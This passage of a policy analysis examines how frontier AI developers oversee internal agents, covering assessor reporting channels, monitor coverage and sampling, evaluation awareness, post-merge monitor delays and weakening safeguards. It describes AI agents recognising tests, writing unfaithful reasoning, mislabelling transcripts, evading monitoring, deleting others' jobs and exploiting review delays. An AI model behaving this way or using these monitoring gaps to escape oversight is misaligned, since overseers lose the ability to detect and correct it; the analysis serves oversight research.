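METR's work at Anthropic seems to have had no agreed route for raising concerns. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors raise concerns with a senior employee first, and take serious or unresolved ones to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also recommend government as a last resort, but think this may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary. Individual assessors should also keep any legal right to act as whistleblowers.

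This order works for a bug, because the company will usually want to fix it. It works less well if the finding concerns the senior employee's own decision, as it could with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Assessors should be able to take such a finding directly to the board or the trust.

Charnock and colleagues don't specify what should count as serious or unresolved. A deadline would settle what counts as unresolved. For example, a finding could go to the board automatically if the company hasn't fixed the problem or explained its refusal within 30 days, so that assessors don't have to accuse anyone of delaying.

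In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a team of outside reviewers with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact sensitive material from their reports but not findings that merely made it look bad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. The two completed assessments predate both promises, and Charnock and colleagues describe none made under either. The eventual agreements may contain an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. Such a clause makes it easier for a developer to agree to an assessment, but it also lets the developer suppress the findings that outsiders most need to see.

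### What the extra channels cost

Every channel takes time from busy people, including the directors. A board that receives separate reports from management, internal audit, an outside auditor, embedded assessors and an employee hotline may develop what auditors call assurance fatigue. Schuett recommends coordinating the work and combining reports where appropriate, a task that professional standards give to the head of internal audit. But a captured head of audit could then soften everyone else's findings as well. Combined reports are fine for routine matters, but the outside auditor and the assessors should keep the right to address the board directly.

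Giving more people access to sensitive material creates security risks. Embedded assessors may overhear things outside their assignment or later join a competitor. Developers can limit these risks with company-managed devices, logs of what assessors open, and a waiting period before assessors may work for a rival. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues think assessors under strong enough restrictions could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. Working on site is also safer than sending credentials for internal systems over the internet.

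The most awkward cost is that a duty to disclose problems can discourage a company from looking for them. On a purely financial view, it gains from running a test only if

*q*(*B* − *D*) > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the test reveals a fault, *B* is what the company saves by learning of it early, *D* is what disclosure costs, and *c* is the cost of the test. Suppose that early discovery would save $10 million, but disclosure would cost $12 million in lawsuits and lost business. The left side is then negative, so the company does better not to look, even if the test is free.

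Real companies have other motives, and *B* rises if somebody else is likely to find the fault anyway. But companies do have reason to fear disclosure. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report it had commissioned from a security consultant about a data breach. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to legal risk while sparing those that refuse to take part.

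Ezell and Bucknall list two policy options that are possible answers. Governments could require certain experiments, so that a company can't avoid bad results by not running them. Governments could also expand legal privileges, which can protect some findings from use in court and so lower *D*. But Ezell and Bucknall also list limiting confidentiality protections, which would have the opposite effect. A workable compromise might protect an early internal report from use in lawsuits while requiring the company to give it to the board and, for serious dangers, to a regulator. Required tests would need protection too, because a company that fears the result can choose a weak version of the test.

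## Why the task-level behaviour of AI agents is hard to observe

Auditors, assessors and employees can report only what somebody has noticed, and a lot can go unnoticed even though AI agents record nearly everything they do. Four obstacles limit observability, the extent to which people can infer a system's relevant behaviour from the available records. There are far too many transcripts for people to read. Some harmful conduct is visible only as a pattern across many sessions. Agents may behave differently when they recognise a test, and their written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what they do. Finally, other AI systems filter and summarise most of the record before a person sees it.

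### The volume of transcripts

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research collected the published figures on human review in November 2026. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so they must cover between 50 and 100 million a week. People therefore read about one in every one to two million transcripts.

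Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's own reporting that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its agents' internal coding sessions, or 10 to 100 in a million, went to people for review. This doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful than Anthropic, because OpenAI's figure dates from March and covers only coding sessions, while Anthropic's covers everything on the internal platform its staff use most.

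The Anthropic figures don't quite match in time either. Those on flags come from a September post by the company, and the 50 readings come from its August risk report, which covers February to July. If agents' work grew quickly over the summer, the 50 readings should be compared with a smaller total, and the true share was somewhat higher. Anthropic may also have added reviewers since. The share would still be very small, because even 500 readings a week would cover at most one transcript in 100,000.

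These shares cover only dedicated safety review. Engineers also see what agents do while working with them, and Anthropic's February risk report lists this informal monitoring as one of its safeguards, alongside automated monitoring of coding agents and of proposed code changes. Informal monitoring probably catches many clumsy mistakes. But an engineer who runs several agents at once mostly checks whether the work is finished, and may never open the transcript.

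If a transcript takes ten minutes to read, reading 50 million a week would take more than 200,000 full-time staff, which no company could hire. Reading the 100,000 flagged transcripts would take about 400. Most of those 400 would spend their days dismissing false alarms, but a company of Anthropic's size could probably afford them, so reading only 50 is partly a choice.

A single project can also produce too much text for anyone to read. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (word fragments), which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time.

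Monitors don't cover everything that agents do. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the company's sampling rates. One monitor processes all the output that models produce with extended reasoning in the most common agent tools, but it doesn't receive the prompts. Without the prompt, output such as "I have deleted the old logs" is hard to judge, because the deletion is harmless if somebody asked for it. A second monitor receives both prompt and output, but it covers only 25 percent of coding agents' consequential actions, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models use tools, and 0.02 percent of the rest. About half of the text from the most common agent tools reaches this second monitor at some point. Some agents at frontier AI developers have also evaded monitoring altogether, so some of their actions don't appear in any sample.

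Outsiders know this much only because the companies chose to publish it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) points out that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose. It proposes that developers report, for example, what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and whether agents usually run without human steering for seconds or days.

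### What fifty transcripts can show

If the 50 transcripts were a random sample of all sessions, the chance that they include a behaviour found in one of every thousand transcripts would be 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 5 percent. People would have to read about 3,000 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. In a week with 50 million transcripts, the behaviour would appear in 50,000 of them, and a random sample of 50 would still probably miss it.

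In practice, people read transcripts that a monitor has flagged, and a good monitor flags harmful ones far more often than harmless ones. How much this helps depends on how well the monitor recognises the particular behaviour. The table uses the same example, 50,000 cases among 50 million transcripts, and assumes that people read 50 transcripts chosen at random from the 100,000 flagged.

| Share of the cases that the monitor flags | Cases among the 100,000 flags | Chance that the 50 readings include one |
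|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 40,000 | Nearly 100 percent |
| 2 percent | 1,000 | About 39 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 100 | About 5 percent |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the monitor is good at flagging the behaviour, reviewers will almost certainly see it. If the monitor flags only 0.2 percent of these cases, the same rate at which it flags transcripts in general, reading flagged transcripts is no better than reading a random sample. If it never flags the behaviour, reviewers could read all 100,000 flagged transcripts without learning that the behaviour exists. They would have to search the transcripts that the monitor passed, and would again need to read about 3,000.

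Serious misconduct is presumably much rarer than this. If it occurs in one transcript in a million, there are 50 cases a week, and a monitor that catches 80 percent of them puts 40 among the 100,000 flags. A random sample of 50 flags would have only a 2 percent chance of including one. Anthropic instead uses a second automated stage, which discards the flags it classifies as false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts for people to read. Reviewers see all 40 cases if that stage works perfectly, but they may see none if it discards everything with a plausible innocent explanation.

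The second stage therefore removes 1,999 of every 2,000 flags, and there is very little public evidence of how well it does so. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarisation and human review steps.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* identifies the same gap in the published tests. Developers test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to show an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these attacks, but not how many then pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI notes that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

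The missing figures matter because the steps multiply. Suppose monitors cover 90 percent of sessions and flag 80 percent of the serious cases they cover, the filter keeps half of those, and reviewers recognise 90 percent of what they read. The chance that somebody recognises a given case is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32

A company that published only the monitor's 80 percent figure would appear to catch most cases, when it actually catches a third. Where the monitor samples 0.2 percent of traffic and everything else is unchanged, the chance of catching a case falls below one in a thousand.

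### Conduct that shows only across many sessions

A person could read an entire transcript and find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from its combination with other sessions. Anthropic has had this problem with its customers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a cyberattack or weapons project can consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has already caught several attacks through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time.

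The same can happen with agents inside the company. Suppose agents compare a faster training method with a safer one 400 times. Each comparison involves a judgement call, such as whether to exclude a doubtful result. Agents with no preference would favour the faster method about half the time, but these agents favour it 230 times. A reviewer who reads one session will find a defensible choice, and one who reads 20 will probably see around 11 or 12 favour the faster method, which is unremarkable. Across all 400, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about three times in a thousand. Something is influencing the agents, although it may be a badly worded instruction rather than a preference of their own.

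To find this, somebody has to think of counting those particular judgement calls. Software could count thousands of other patterns, but at the same standard every 1,000 harmless patterns would produce about three false alarms, and an expert would have to investigate each one. That workload is manageable, but thinking of the right pattern is harder, because the number of things an agent could do slightly too often has no obvious limit.

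Sampling makes such patterns harder to see. Suppose a harmful plan takes four steps, each in a separate session, and any one step may look like ordinary work on its own. A monitor that reads a random quarter of the actions has a 68 percent chance of seeing at least one step, but only a 0.4 percent chance of seeing all four.

When agents cooperate, part of the evidence is in the messages between them. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to consider when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. In their paper on embedded assessors, Charnock and colleagues report that the visit to OpenAI grew from two planned days to six, and that the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. These investigators already knew that an attack had happened and which agents to examine. A company that wants to discover coordination nobody suspects has to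 search continuously without that knowledge.

### Behaviour under test and stated reasoning

A company that can't read every session can try to learn how a model tends to behave by testing it before use. This works only if the model behaves in tests as it does in actual use, but Pistillo and colleagues cite several studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour.

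Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 1 percent of real sessions, but recognises 90 percent of tests and never oversteps in those. Testers will see it overstep in only 0.1 percent of tests. They could correct for this by multiplying by ten if they knew how often the model recognises a test. They could estimate this by looking for remarks in the model's written reasoning that the situation seems artificial, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

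Researchers can check alignment tests by running them on a model they have deliberately trained to be misaligned. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests have recently failed to distinguish such models from those in actual use. This makes a pass much weaker evidence of alignment. Combining the kinds of evidence in Anthropic's risk report, described above, lowers the odds of hidden misalignment only because a sound model is more likely than a misaligned one to produce good results. If both would pass equally often, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

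An agent's written reasoning often shows things that its actions don't, such as whether it knew it was crossing a limit. But an agent can leave out a consideration that influenced it. *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, a study of automated monitors that look for sabotage, found that monitors reading an agent's reasoning were significantly more effective when the agent didn't know about the monitoring. An agent that works on the company's own code has many chances to find out about the monitoring, and later models may learn about it in training. Anthropic withheld details of some weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of training data.

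Training can also make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. If the process that grades the model's answers also has access to its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well without changing how it acts. A monitor would then find fewer suspicious passages in the reasoning, and managers could easily mistake this for an improvement in the model.

An agent's written reasoning can still be useful to a reviewer. If an agent writes that it is exceeding its permissions, that is good evidence that it is, even if it may have omitted other things. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

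### AI systems that report on AI systems

A developer with tens of millions of transcripts a week has little choice but to let AI models read them. At Anthropic, a model flags transcripts, an automated filter decides which to keep, and a model summarises those before a person looks at them. AI agents also help create the data and environments in which the company tests new models, and they summarise and analyse the results. A manager who checks the monitoring against the tests may therefore be comparing two accounts that similar models prepared.

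The simplest danger is that a summary omits the decisive detail. Blind spots shared by the monitor and the agent are harder to correct. Both monitors in Anthropic's August list are Claude models, and so are the agents they check. A monitor trained similarly to the agent may fail to flag a shortcut the agent takes. Using another company's model as a monitor might help, but a developer may not want to send records of its research to a competitor.

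An AI system might also misreport on purpose. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe high-stakes simulations in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers designed these scenarios to study such failures, so the results show that models can deliberately mislabel transcripts, but not how often they do so in real work. The possibility is still serious for a monitoring system, because a wrong label alone can prevent any human from reading a transcript.

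AI auditors may also miss things without intending to mislead. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, summarises a January 2026 study of pre-deployment audits. The audits caught models that committed sabotage openly, but only when people read the transcripts, because AI auditors on their own missed the subtler acts. Human reviewers at Anthropic have less opportunity to catch what its AI monitors miss, because they mostly see what those monitors have already flagged as suspicious.

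AI systems can influence human judgement as well as the evidence behind it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which agents assisting people had covert instructions to favour one option, and the people chose that option 86 percent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't give the share who would have chosen it without the agent, so the figure doesn't measure how much the agents changed people's minds. It does show that a person's approval is poor protection when the same agent has prepared the options and the case for each.

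### Agents' work in Ouchi's table

Ouchi's table sorts work by whether managers understand how it produces its result and whether they can measure that result. Agents' tasks belong in different parts of the table. Speeding up a training program resembles the fashion boutique's work, because a manager can measure the gain in speed without following the method. But that measurement won't show a side effect in another team's system. Deleting old data by a fixed procedure is closer to the tin-can factory's work, because a supervisor can check the steps.

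Deciding whether a new training method makes a model more honest is like the work of a research laboratory. Nobody can write down steps that reliably lead to the right answer, or fully check an answer once they have one. Ouchi recommends relying on shared values for this kind of work. An AI developer tries to give its models suitable values through alignment training, but it has to judge the result from tests that the models may recognise and from their stated reasoning, which may be incomplete. Developers therefore need to trust their agents more for safety research than for most other work, but they can't yet show that this trust is justified.

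The obstacles can also change where a task belongs in the table. Every step of the data deletion is in a transcript, but a company can control that work by watching behaviour only if a monitor covers the session or a person reads it. Otherwise, the company is relying on the agent's values there too.

### What managers and the board lose

Managers need to recognise a behaviour before they can write a standard for it. A rule against editing another team's files is easy to apply, but a rule against deliberately doing a task badly is much harder to apply, because the reviewer would have to know how well the agent could have done the task. In new research, nobody knows that. Flagging every result that is worse than expected would soon produce more flags than anyone could examine, since most disappointing results in research come from honest work.

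Managers also rely on totals, which hide conduct that is rare or coordinated. Suppose 300 agents work together on something forbidden and the monitor flags every one of them, raising the weekly count from 100,000 to 100,300. Even if flags were independent and occurred at a constant rate, chance alone would typically shift the weekly count by about 316, the square root of 100,000. Real totals vary more because staff use agents more in some weeks than in others. The manager has no reason to notice the extra 300 flags unless somebody groups them by project, time or cause. A single very serious case is even harder to notice because it adds only one flag to the total.

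The board receives a conclusion that may sound stronger than the evidence behind it. A quarterly report might state that monitors cover nearly all agent activity and that reviewers found no serious misconduct. Both statements could be true, but Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's claim of near-complete coverage applies only to its "most-used internal platform", and that OpenAI claims to monitor only "most" settings. At 50 a week, reviewers would have read 650 transcripts in the quarter, out of at least 650 million. These results are reasonable evidence against the kinds of misconduct that monitors recognise well, but very weak evidence against subtle sabotage of research. The directors couldn't tell from the report that the evidence was weaker for sabotage.

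Even ten times as much human review would help only with behaviour that the monitor already flags. Directors would do better to ask which transcripts the reviewers choose from, and what the company knows about the transcripts that reviewers never see.

### Fuller records and better monitors

Supporters of automated monitoring can fairly reply that human staff leave much poorer records than agents do. A company can often log an agent's every command together with the reasoning behind it, and rerun a task to see whether the same thing happens again. No company keeps such a log for its engineers, and a manager can't repeat an engineer's work under the same conditions. Automated monitors can also review work equally closely at any hour.

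Monitors are improving too. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* tested a method called extract-and-evaluate, in which a monitor picks out the relevant parts of the record and then judges them. In one set of coding tasks, the method raised the sabotage detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method, and in others it did about as well as the alternatives or better. The study also found that models that reason in writing are easier to monitor than those that don't.

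In the same study, however, monitors given less of the record often did better than monitors given the agent's full reasoning and actions. A complete transcript is therefore not always better evidence, at least for a monitor that can't pick out what matters. The gain from using less of the record was largest for a monitor based on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and the newest models may handle long records better.

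Outside tests are useful evidence because the testers, not the developer, choose what the monitor must find. Apollo Research has tested the automated reviewers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools by inserting failures of varying severity into real agent sessions and measuring what the reviewers missed. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, know of no published test of the human reviewers later in the process. These results also go out of date quickly. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers change their monitoring continuously, so a weakness found in March may be gone by June, and a new one may have replaced it.

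Records of an agent's actions are most useful once somebody knows that something has gone wrong. If those records exist, investigators can trace what the agent did in far more detail than they could for a human employee. When an agent that Anthropic wasn't monitoring deleted other people's computing jobs, the company thought the deletion was a mistake but had no monitoring record to confirm this.

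Records are less useful for uncovering a problem that nobody suspects, and human staff have some advantages over AI agents in this respect. Colleagues notice odd behaviour, complain about it and sometimes report it. A scheme that needed several hundred employees would probably leak because each would decide separately whether to take part, whereas several hundred copies of one model may all be inclined to decide the same way.

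Growth in agent use also offsets part of any improvement in monitoring. OpenAI's use of agents, relative to its human workforce, rose by roughly 80 percent between August and November. If the number of harmful sessions grows at the same rate, the share that monitors miss must fall by about 44 percent to keep the number of missed sessions constant.

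## How oversight fails when the signal exists

Flagging a harmful session prevents harm only if somebody acts on the flag in time. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues examined how this can go wrong inside a developer whose agents write its code. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to code, infrastructure, tests or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. A company can reach that state even if it has kept every transcript and every component is working.

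They assumed a developer with reasonable safeguards, including monitors, human code review and sandboxes (restricted environments for running agents). They then applied three methods from safety engineering. They used the first to find gaps in a plan of who controls what, the second to find commands that cause harm in the wrong circumstances, and the third to find problems that build up while everyone works normally.

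### Powers without a named holder

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis starts from a document that describes how people intend to run a system. AI developers don't publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic developer, using safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They listed 21 control relationships and asked who acts in each, on what, and how that person learns the result. When they couldn't find an answer in the sources, they recorded a gap. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

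The public record covers monitoring and code review in fair detail, and most gaps there concern whether a control is fast or large enough. It contains much less about who maintains the rules. Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for four tasks: updating the policy on what a model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops, and reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

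Suppose a reviewer finds at night that several agents are misusing the same permission, but doesn't know who may pause the model across the company. The head of research doesn't know whether that power belongs to her or to the head of security. The board has read that the company can pause a model, but doesn't know that nobody has settled who decides. All three lack information about the company that no transcript would contain. California's SB 53 allows 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent threat, which is short if staff first have to work out who sends the report.

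Automated controls have a similar gap. Sandboxes, access controls and lists of permitted commands enforce rules, but the sources don't identify who writes those rules. A control can enforce its list perfectly and still permit a command that somebody should have removed months ago. Nobody is likely to notice unless a manager has the job of reviewing the whole list.

The only named power to widen deployment belongs to an executive safety officer, who may put a model into temporary internal use before a full audit is complete. According to Carlucci and colleagues' detailed table, this officer can also restrict deployment when making decisions about scaling, but no one is named as having the power to pull back a model already in use. They also found no stated channel through which the officer learns how either kind of decision turned out, so an officer who widened a model's use may not hear that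 it is going badly.

Something missing from a company's published documents may still exist inside the company. OpenAI shut down a service and paused training last summer, so someone there has the power to do both. The documents have also changed since the study, which used version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 took effect in July.

### Stop commands that come too late

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with the losses a company wants to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Analysts then diagram who commands whom and what feedback they receive. For each command, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, lasted too long, or ended too soon.

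Carlucci and colleagues drew a simple diagram of safety and security staff, an engineer, a coding agent and the codebase. One dangerous command they identified is an order from the safety staff to stop an agent after it has produced something harmful. The order is correct and might have worked ten minutes earlier. They trace late orders to four causes but don't sort them by level of control, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

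| Why the order comes late | Who lacks what |
|---|---|
| The reviewer has to wait for approval | The manager or executive who must approve hasn't seen the evidence |
| The warning is delayed or sits in a queue | Reviewers don't know that there is a problem |
| Routine reports bury the warning | Reviewers don't know which report matters |
| Other automated systems have already picked up the agent's output | Whoever gives the order doesn't know where the output has gone |

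More information would help with all four, though for approval, giving the reviewer authority to act would help more, as the delay model above showed. In the study's other causes, people know enough but still don't act. Reviewers may have seen so many false alarms that a real one no longer worries them. They may assume that another team is dealing with it, or that halting an expensive run will count against them.

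When reviewers can stop agents on their own authority, a mistaken stop can also make later ones less likely, because colleagues lose trust in the reviewer who ordered it. A company that wants fast stops has to accept some unnecessary ones and make sure they don't harm anyone's career.

Flags reach people. OpenAI reported about 1,000 escalations of moderate severity over five months, roughly six or seven a day. It is less clear whether the response to them works. Carlucci and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement from April that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

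### A monitor's report after the merge

Because OpenAI's monitoring has a half-hour delay, an accurate warning can arrive on schedule and still be too late. In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to tidy up the program that launches training jobs. The agent removes a check on who may start a job and explains that the check was redundant. The monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, which shows that the agent could not confirm this.

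| Time | Event | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The session ends, and the engineer submits the code with the agent's explanation | The engineer hasn't read the agent's reasoning |
| 10:12 | A reviewer approves the change and merges it into the shared codebase | The reviewer has no score from the monitor |
| 10:20 | New training jobs start without the check | The teams running them don't know that it has gone |
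| 10:30 | The monitor flags the session | The reviewer has moved on and doesn't see the flag |
| 10:50 | A member of the monitoring staff opens the flag | She can't tell from it whether anyone has merged the change |
| 11:20 | She reaches the engineer, who restores the check | Neither knows who started jobs in the past hour |

An order to stop the agent would have achieved nothing after 10:00, because the session was over. The monitoring staff needed to stop the change instead, but it was already in use by 10:30.

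The research manager may never learn that anything went wrong. A person reviewed the change before the merge, and the monitor reported within 30 minutes, so both teams met their targets. The manager would have to match the monitor's records with the code-review records to see that the warning came 18 minutes after the decision it should have informed.

A monitor that reports after the merge doesn't stop harmful changes from going into use, but the board is likely to think of it as a second barrier alongside review. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of harmful changes and the monitor independently catches 80 percent. If both ran before the merge, they would stop 92 percent. If the monitor always reports afterwards, the company stops 60 percent and discovers another 32 percent once they are in use. A report that 92 percent were "detected" would be accurate in both cases, so the board could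 not tell from it how many were stopped.

OpenAI's monitor already covers around 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, so wider coverage would not have helped here. Whether a score arrives in time depends on how quickly the company merges the change. A change that waits overnight for a reviewer has its score by morning, but a small or urgent one may be merged before its score arrives. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that people merged agents' changes several times faster than human ones in public GitHub projects. Merge speeds may well differ in a developer's private codebase.

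### Safeguards that loosen together

Analysts using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) assume that everyday work always varies a little, and look for tolerable variations that could combine into something dangerous. Carlucci and colleagues divided the developer's work into an engineer giving tasks, an agent writing code, staff and software integrating it, and a pipeline monitoring it. This work depends on the computing infrastructure and on the policies set by leadership, safety and security staff.

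Those policies shape all four activities. The same people, directly or indirectly, decide how engineers learn to use agents, what the sandbox allows, how much review a change needs and when the monitor raises a flag. If they are under pressure to speed up work, are tired of false alarms or have come to trust the agents, they will tend to relax all four.

These steps can have a much larger effect together than any one of them has alone. If four safeguards each miss 10 percent of harmful changes, independently of each other, one harmful change in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard weakens and misses 20 percent, 16 in 10,000 get through. The person in charge of each safeguard sees its failure rate double, while the company's overall failure rate rises sixteenfold. Managers need to see the four trends side by side, and the board needs to know that all four safeguards are getting worse.

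Evidence from public code projects is mixed on whether review weakens over time. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) compared similar human-written and agent-written changes to public projects. Among contributors without special privileges, 82.7 percent of human-written changes received outside review, compared with 63.6 percent of agent-written ones. This shows that agent changes were held to a lower standard, but not that the standard fell over time. Agarwal and colleagues found that review improved. The share of merged agent changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 towards the human rate of about 14 percent by early 2026.

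The paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. It warns that its comparison of agents with humans can reverse, depending on whether the developer who assigned the agent's task counts as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person who looked at 40.1 percent of agent changes. So drift is not inevitable, and a company has to measure its own review to know whether it is weakening.

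### A new model under the old monitor

Drift takes months to make a monitor outdated, but a model upgrade can do it overnight because the new agent may make different mistakes, work longer without help or explain itself in a different style. The danger is greatest if staff start using the model before the company has finished testing it, which the safety officer's power to authorise temporary use allows.

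After a model upgrade, the monitoring staff lack experience with the new model, and managers may not know that last month's detection rate no longer applies. A dashboard that read "80 percent of planted attacks detected" before the upgrade still shows that figure the next morning, although it was measured on the old model. The executive who approved the upgrade probably saw test results for the new model but none for the monitor used to oversee it.

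Anthropic has added a partial safeguard. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review for signs of misalignment before agents based on a new model are used more widely inside the company. A day may be enough to find conspicuous misconduct, but it seems short for finding out what the monitor misses, since that requires collecting new examples and checking them by hand.

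### Agent-written code as the baseline

Agents read the existing codebase to learn how to write the next change. Once people merge that change, later agents read it too. Reviewers also use existing code and tests to judge what is normal, so agents' habits can become the standard reviewers apply to agents' later work.

Suppose agents tend to write code that logs a warning when a permission is missing instead of stopping the program. They also write tests that expect the warning. A year later, an agent makes the same choice in a more sensitive part of the code, and every test passes. The reviewer sees a change that matches the existing code and can't tell that agents wrote that code too. The manager sees a high pass rate but not how many of the tests an agent wrote.

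This could happen quickly. If a codebase grows by 5 percent a month, nobody deletes anything, and agents write 90 percent of the additions, agents will have written about 40 percent of it after a year. The growth rate is invented, but Claude already writes more than 90 percent of the code merged at Anthropic. Agent-written tests aren't necessarily worse than human ones, and there are probably more of them. The problem arises only where agents share a consistent bias, because their tests are least likely to reveal it there.

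### The agent's explanation and its reviewer

Even a careful reviewer may check the code only against the agent's explanation, as Carlucci and colleagues warned above, without asking whether the code should do what the agent claims. The reviewer has all the code but no independent account of what the change should do. The manager's records show only that a human approved the change.

The study does not measure this effect. The closest experimental evidence is in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that tests whether the function's result is right. Some assertions came with an explanation in plain English. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the rate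 expected from guessing. They were equally confident about both kinds.

Explanations gave no overall benefit. Accurate judgements were less likely with poor explanations than with good ones, and poor explanations raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5 (compared with 3.99 when there was no explanation). This supports the worry that plausible explanations make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. But the functions were short exercises, and the explanations only restated the assertion. An agent defending a large change might be more persuasive, though its reviewer would also know the codebase and could run the code.

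By contrast, the 34 participants in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) trusted an AI reviewer more when it gave fuller explanations, but their trust did not correlate with whether they followed its recommendation. The sample is small, and the explanations came from a reviewing tool instead of the code's author, but the experiment suggests that people can feel reassured without changing their decision.

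Reviewers report being careful. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who rated independent reasoning above both tests and explanations when deciding on AI-written changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5 percent of respondents said they check such changes more deeply because AI code can look clean and still be wrong. These answers deserve some weight, but the programmers whom Kaufman and colleagues tested were confident too, and people are unlikely to notice this kind of influence on themselves.

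People may rely less on an AI if they have to work on a problem before seeing its answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments that found this, and others in which explanations increased reliance on an AI whether or not it was right. A reviewer with a long queue may not be able to spare the effort to work on each problem first.

A good explanation could also make the monitor's delay more harmful. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded to agents' changes faster, and finished sooner, when the descriptions were better structured. This may be because simpler changes are easier to describe. But if clear writing itself speeds up approval, a well-explained mistake is more likely to enter the codebase before the monitor has reported on it. FRAM is meant to find combinations like this, in which no single part has failed.

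### How far the evidence goes

The findings about missing owners are the firmest, because anyone can check them against the documents. The published design clearly allows the monitor's score to arrive after a merge, but nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. The four patterns from FRAM are hypotheses, and Carlucci and colleagues had not confirmed that any of them occurs. Engineers normally use FRAM by watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to go.

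The STPA analysis does not rank the dangers, because it had no data on their frequency or severity. A developer could use the results as a list of things to look for, but not to decide which to fix first. Other analysts might also have drawn the diagrams differently. A language model generated about 250 scenarios for the analysis, and another copy of the model grouped them into about 30 types. The researchers checked the scenarios, but warn that using the model may have skewed what they considered. They discarded some ideas, including one pattern that was unrealistic given the safeguards they assumed.

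Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, had applied ideas from STPA to AI six months earlier. They studied a single control loop, in which people direct a system that contains an AI while it is running. They left out the managers and regulators above those people, so their analysis could not reveal a power that nobody owns or a policy that weakens several safeguards at once.

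Even so, the two papers identify some of the same failures. Human controllers may act too slowly or rely on an outdated picture of the AI. They may also relax a safeguard after a quiet period that was only luck, or refuse to switch off a system because the organisation has come to depend on it. Barrett and colleagues add that controls often decay long before an accident, which then results from several weaknesses at once. The agreement is encouraging but not independent, because Sean Fillingham co-wrote both papers and both use STPA.

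The earlier study goes further on deception by including an AI that behaves well in tests and pursues other goals later, or that feeds false information to its overseers. Carlucci and colleagues list misleading feedback among their STPA scenarios, but their four patterns assume that nobody is trying to defeat the controls. In the timeline above, the agent's change got through because of ordinary scheduling. An agent that knew about the delay could exploit it, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards.

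## Cases from 2023 to 2026

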